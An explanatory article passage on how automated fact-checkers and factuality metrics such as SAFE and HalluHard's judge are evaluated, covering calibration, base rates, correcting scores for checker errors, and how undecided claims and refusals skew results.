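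The method may favour general-purpose language models, though. People saw an item only if at least one of the four models had contradicted its label, so any wrong label that all four accepted stayed in the test. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but similar models probably share some of their mistakes. The exact order is therefore uncertain, but a lead of a point or two on the original labels clearly means little.

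### Does the confidence score mean anything?

A checker is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) × |accuracy of bin *b* − average confidence of bin *b*|,

where *n_b* is the number of verdicts in the bin and *n* the total. Suppose a checker gives 60 verdicts with an average confidence of 95%, of which 85% are right, and 40 with an average of 70%, of which 65% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

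Confidence scores can have a low calibration error without being useful. A checker that reports 75% confidence in every verdict and is right 75% of the time has no calibration error, but an editor can't use its scores to decide which verdicts to review.

Asking a model how confident it is works badly. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, found that models judging claims from memory were systematically overconfident. On scientific claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.235. The study reduced this to 0.129 by combining two other signals:

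- **Certainty** is the gap between the probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false" as its next word.
- **Consistency** comes from having the model explain the claim twice, once assuming that it is true and once assuming that it is false. An entailment model estimates how strongly the explanations contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus that estimate.

For example, if a model assigns "true" a probability of 90% and "false" 6%, its certainty is the difference, 0.84. If the contradiction averages 0.40, consistency is 0.60, and the harmonic mean of certainty and consistency is 0.70. A model that has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia should produce much the same facts whether it is told to assume that Sydney is the capital or isn't. An error of 0.129 is still large. The certainty formula also wrongly returns its maximum of 1 whenever the two most likely words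 mean the same thing, such as "True" and "true", even if "False" is close behind.

Web search can make a model's answers more accurate but its confidence less informative. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four models on 783 factual questions with and without search. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 41.4% to 74.7%, but it also inflated the models' confidence and worsened their calibration. The number of searches was a better indicator of likely errors. GPT-5-mini was right 94% of the time when it chose not to search, 86% after one search and 65% after two, presumably because it searched more on harder questions. The study tested question answering rather than claim checking, but a checker that searches in a loop could easily record how many searches it makes.

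*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* reports the opposite. On its 95 claims, plain web search lowered GPT-5.4's calibration error from 0.022 to 0.010. The model was already right on 97% of these claims without searching, so there was little room for overconfidence. The paper's own checker, which could also answer "uncertain", had a higher calibration error of 0.051.

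Part of that may come from the scoring, which counts every "uncertain" verdict as wrong, so a checker looks overconfident even when it is right that the evidence is insufficient. If the six "uncertain" verdicts among the 95 shared a bin and had an average confidence of 50%, they alone would add about 0.03. Developers who want to calibrate all three verdicts need test claims for which "uncertain" can be the right answer.

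### When false claims are rare

None of these tests directly measures whether verdicts are true. The closest substitute is accuracy on carefully labelled claims, which may not carry over to other claims. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that deliberately reworded claims cut accuracy from 78.7% to 53.7% in one test. Even with ordinary claims and unchanged error rates, the chance that a verdict is correct depends on what share of the claims are false.

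Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. The checker flags 90% of the false claims and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones:

- It flags 45 of the 50 false claims.
- It also flags 95 of the 950 true claims.
- Of the 140 flags, 45 are right, or 32%.

The checker's overall accuracy is 90%, yet two out of three flags are false alarms. The 860 claims it doesn't flag are much safer, since only 5 of them are false. In general, if a share *p* of claims is false, the checker catches a share *h* of those and wrongly flags a share *a* of the true ones, then

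share of flags that are right = *hp* / (*hp* + *a*(1 − *p*)).

| False claims per 1,000 | Right flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 620 | 558 | 38 | 94% |

The last row has the same proportion of false claims as AVeriTeC's test set. A developer who tested this checker on that set would find that 94% of its flags were right, but a newspaper that used it on its own articles might find that most of the flags were wrong. For even half of the flags to be right when 50 claims in 1,000 are false, the checker would have to wrongly flag fewer than 5% of the true claims.

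A second check of the flagged claims helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the errors were independent, running the same checker again would leave about 40 of the 45 correct flags and 10 of the 95 false alarms, so 81% of the remaining flags would be correct. But a second run would change nothing if the checker always gave the same verdict on the same claim. Using a different search engine, a different model or a person for the second check would be more useful than running the same checker again.

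### How SAFE scores a language model

Base rates matter just as much when a checker measures how often a language model says false things, because most of a good model's claims are true. SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, is the best-known tool for this. Wei and colleagues introduced it in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It works in six steps:

1. A language model splits an answer into short claims.
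2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name.
3. It discards claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. For each remaining claim, it writes a Google query, reads the snippets, and uses them to write the next query, for five searches in all.
5. It decides whether the snippets support the claim.
6. The tool combines the verdicts into a score for the answer.

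The score, F1@K, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, up to a maximum of 1, where *K* is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should have. With *K* = 64, an answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.63, for a score of 0.70. An answer with five claims, all supported, would rank higher on precision alone, but it scores only 0.14 because its recall is 0.08.

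To test SAFE, Wei and colleagues compared its verdicts with crowdworkers' labels for about 16,000 claims from biographies. The two agreed on 72% of the claims. Wei and colleagues then researched a random 100 of the disputed claims themselves, with full internet access. They sided with SAFE in 76 cases and with the crowdworkers in 19. If SAFE and the crowdworkers were right whenever they agreed, SAFE would have been right on about 93% of all the claims and the crowdworkers on 77%.

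That estimate is generous, because SAFE and the crowdworkers must sometimes have made the same mistake. Wei and colleagues were also judging their own system, and the crowdworkers used only Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web. A crowdworker who correctly found no support in Wikipedia would be marked wrong if another site had it.

Later researchers criticised almost every step. Song and colleagues point out that SAFE took its instructions for splitting text from FActScore, which was designed for biographies and tested only on them. On other text, SAFE extracts claims that don't need checking ("3.2 is a number") or can't be checked ("My grandpa assembled a TV"). It also splits one fact into several overlapping claims. It split a sentence about Longwood House into the claims that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. The first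 two add easy points to the score. The relevance step also sometimes discards claims that could be checked.

In 360 comparisons, annotators preferred SAFE's list of claims to VeriScore's only 26 times. They were choosing the list with less uncheckable content, which VeriScore was built to reduce, so the result is weak evidence about the other steps.

SAFE also does worse on harder claims. In the calibration study by Wang and colleagues, SAFE with GPT-4o had an F1 of only 0.44 for true claims on HoVER, a dataset whose claims require facts from several pages. Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but the result is plausible because SAFE relies on search snippets, and a snippet is unlikely to connect facts from different pages.

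### HalluHard's judge

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, built a judge that reads the pages themselves. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model has to cite a source for every factual claim. For programming, the judge examines the whole answer for invented packages and functions. In the other three fields it checks a sample of up to five claims per answer:

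1. A language model extracts claims together with their citations.
2. A planner searches for the cited source and other evidence, five results at a time. It stops when it has enough, or after five searches.
3. In each round, the judge fetches the full text of up to two web pages and one PDF.
4. An embedding model selects the most relevant text, up to about 1,500 words.
5. The judge decides whether the source exists as cited, and whether it fully supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

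A claim counts as a hallucination if the source it cites doesn't exist or doesn't support it. One claim cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and said the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. A checker that only confirmed that the paper exists would have missed this error.

Two postgraduates took about ten hours to extract and judge more than 120 claims from ten answers about research. They agreed on whether the source supported the content for 92.5% of the claims. The table compares three automatic judges with the postgraduates' consensus.

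| Judge | Source exists as cited | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge scores six points higher than SAFE on content, a difference of about seven claims. In half of the cases where the judge was right and SAFE was wrong, SAFE's snippets lacked the necessary text. In the other half, the two differed in strictness. Many of the judge's own errors also came from strictness. For example, it rejected a genuine citation because the article ended on page 645 and the citation said 644. In a separate test on legal claims, a person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 86% of those about content, but the reviewer saw each decision first, which may have encouraged agreement.

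Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 30.2% with web search and 60.0% without it. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 38.2% and 53.8%. Both models are now well behind the best. A true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited page doesn't fully support it, so the rates with search don't mean that a third of what the models wrote was false. This measure is useful to readers who want to follow up the citations, but it isn't comparable with SAFE's, which accepts support from any page.

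The judge's errors also limit how precise the rates can be. If it disagrees with people on 12% of claims and every disagreement goes the same way, a measured rate of 30% could mean a true rate as low as 18% or as high as 42%. The real error is probably smaller because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Checking more claims would reduce the sampling error but not the error from the judge.

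### Correcting a score for the checker's mistakes

If developers know how often a checker makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the score. Suppose it marks 90% of true claims as supported, and also 20% of false ones. For a language model whose claims are true 80% of the time, the observed score is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

The checker rejects some true claims and accepts some false ones, and the result is four points too low. Solving for the true rate gives

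true rate = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*),

where *q* is the observed share of supported claims, *s* the share of true claims marked as supported and *f* the share of false claims marked as supported. Here it is (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.80. Epidemiologists correct for imperfect medical tests in the same way.

The formula shows that a checker's errors shrink the measured differences between models. With these error rates, a model whose claims were all true would score 90%, one whose claims were all false would score 20%, and a real difference of ten points would appear as seven. In the comparison with FIRE, SAFE running on GPT-4o-mini accepted 80% of true claims and caught 60% of false ones, so *s* is 0.8, *f* is 0.4, and a ten-point difference would appear as four.

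The ranking of models stays correct as long as the checker's error rates are the same for every model, but they may differ. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time, but the second writes about obscure subjects, where the checker finds support for only 75% of true claims. The first scores 76% and the second 64%, even though they are equally accurate. Developers should measure the error rates separately for each model and subject, using claims from the answers they are scoring.

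That takes a lot of human work. If people label 100 true claims and 25 false ones to estimate *s* and *f*, the corrected rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, before counting the sampling error in *q*. The correction removes the bias, but with so few labels the result is too uncertain to separate two models five points apart. It also assumes the human labels are correct, which the findings of Seo and colleagues make doubtful.

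### What happens to the undecided claims?

Even with a perfect checker, the score depends on how developers count undecided claims. Suppose it marks 70 claims as supported, 10 as contradicted and 20 as undecided. Supported claims are 70% of the total, or 87.5% of those with a definite verdict. The share of all 100 claims that is true could be from 70% to 90%.

Counting undecided claims as unsupported makes sense for measuring how much of an answer a reader could confirm. Using the same score to estimate how much of the answer is true assumes that every undecided claim is false. Leaving undecided claims out assumes that they are true as often as the decided ones, which is unlikely if the web has no evidence for or against the claims a model invents.

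Including undecided claims in the total can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model has 70 supported claims, 10 contradicted and 20 undecided, and a second has 76 supported, 16 contradicted and 8 undecided. The second model leads by 76% to 70% if the total includes undecided claims, but trails by 83% to 87.5% if it doesn't. Publishing all three counts lets readers calculate either score.

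Refusals to answer cause a similar problem. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to avoid claims it had not reliably learned, then asked it for 500 biographies. The model refused 252 of the requests. In the biographies it did write, 56.2% of all claims were supported. Another common measure takes the share of supported claims in each biography and averages them, counting every refusal as fully supported. The model scored 76.4% on that measure, but its average without the refusals works out at about 52%. Both measures leave out claims that the checker labelled "not known".

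The model scored 20 points higher on the first measure and 42 points higher on the second than a version given ordinary training, but it produced 2,561 supported claims, compared with 5,061 for the other version. A model that refused every request would score 100%, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the higher score partly reflects a more cautious model rather than better biographies.
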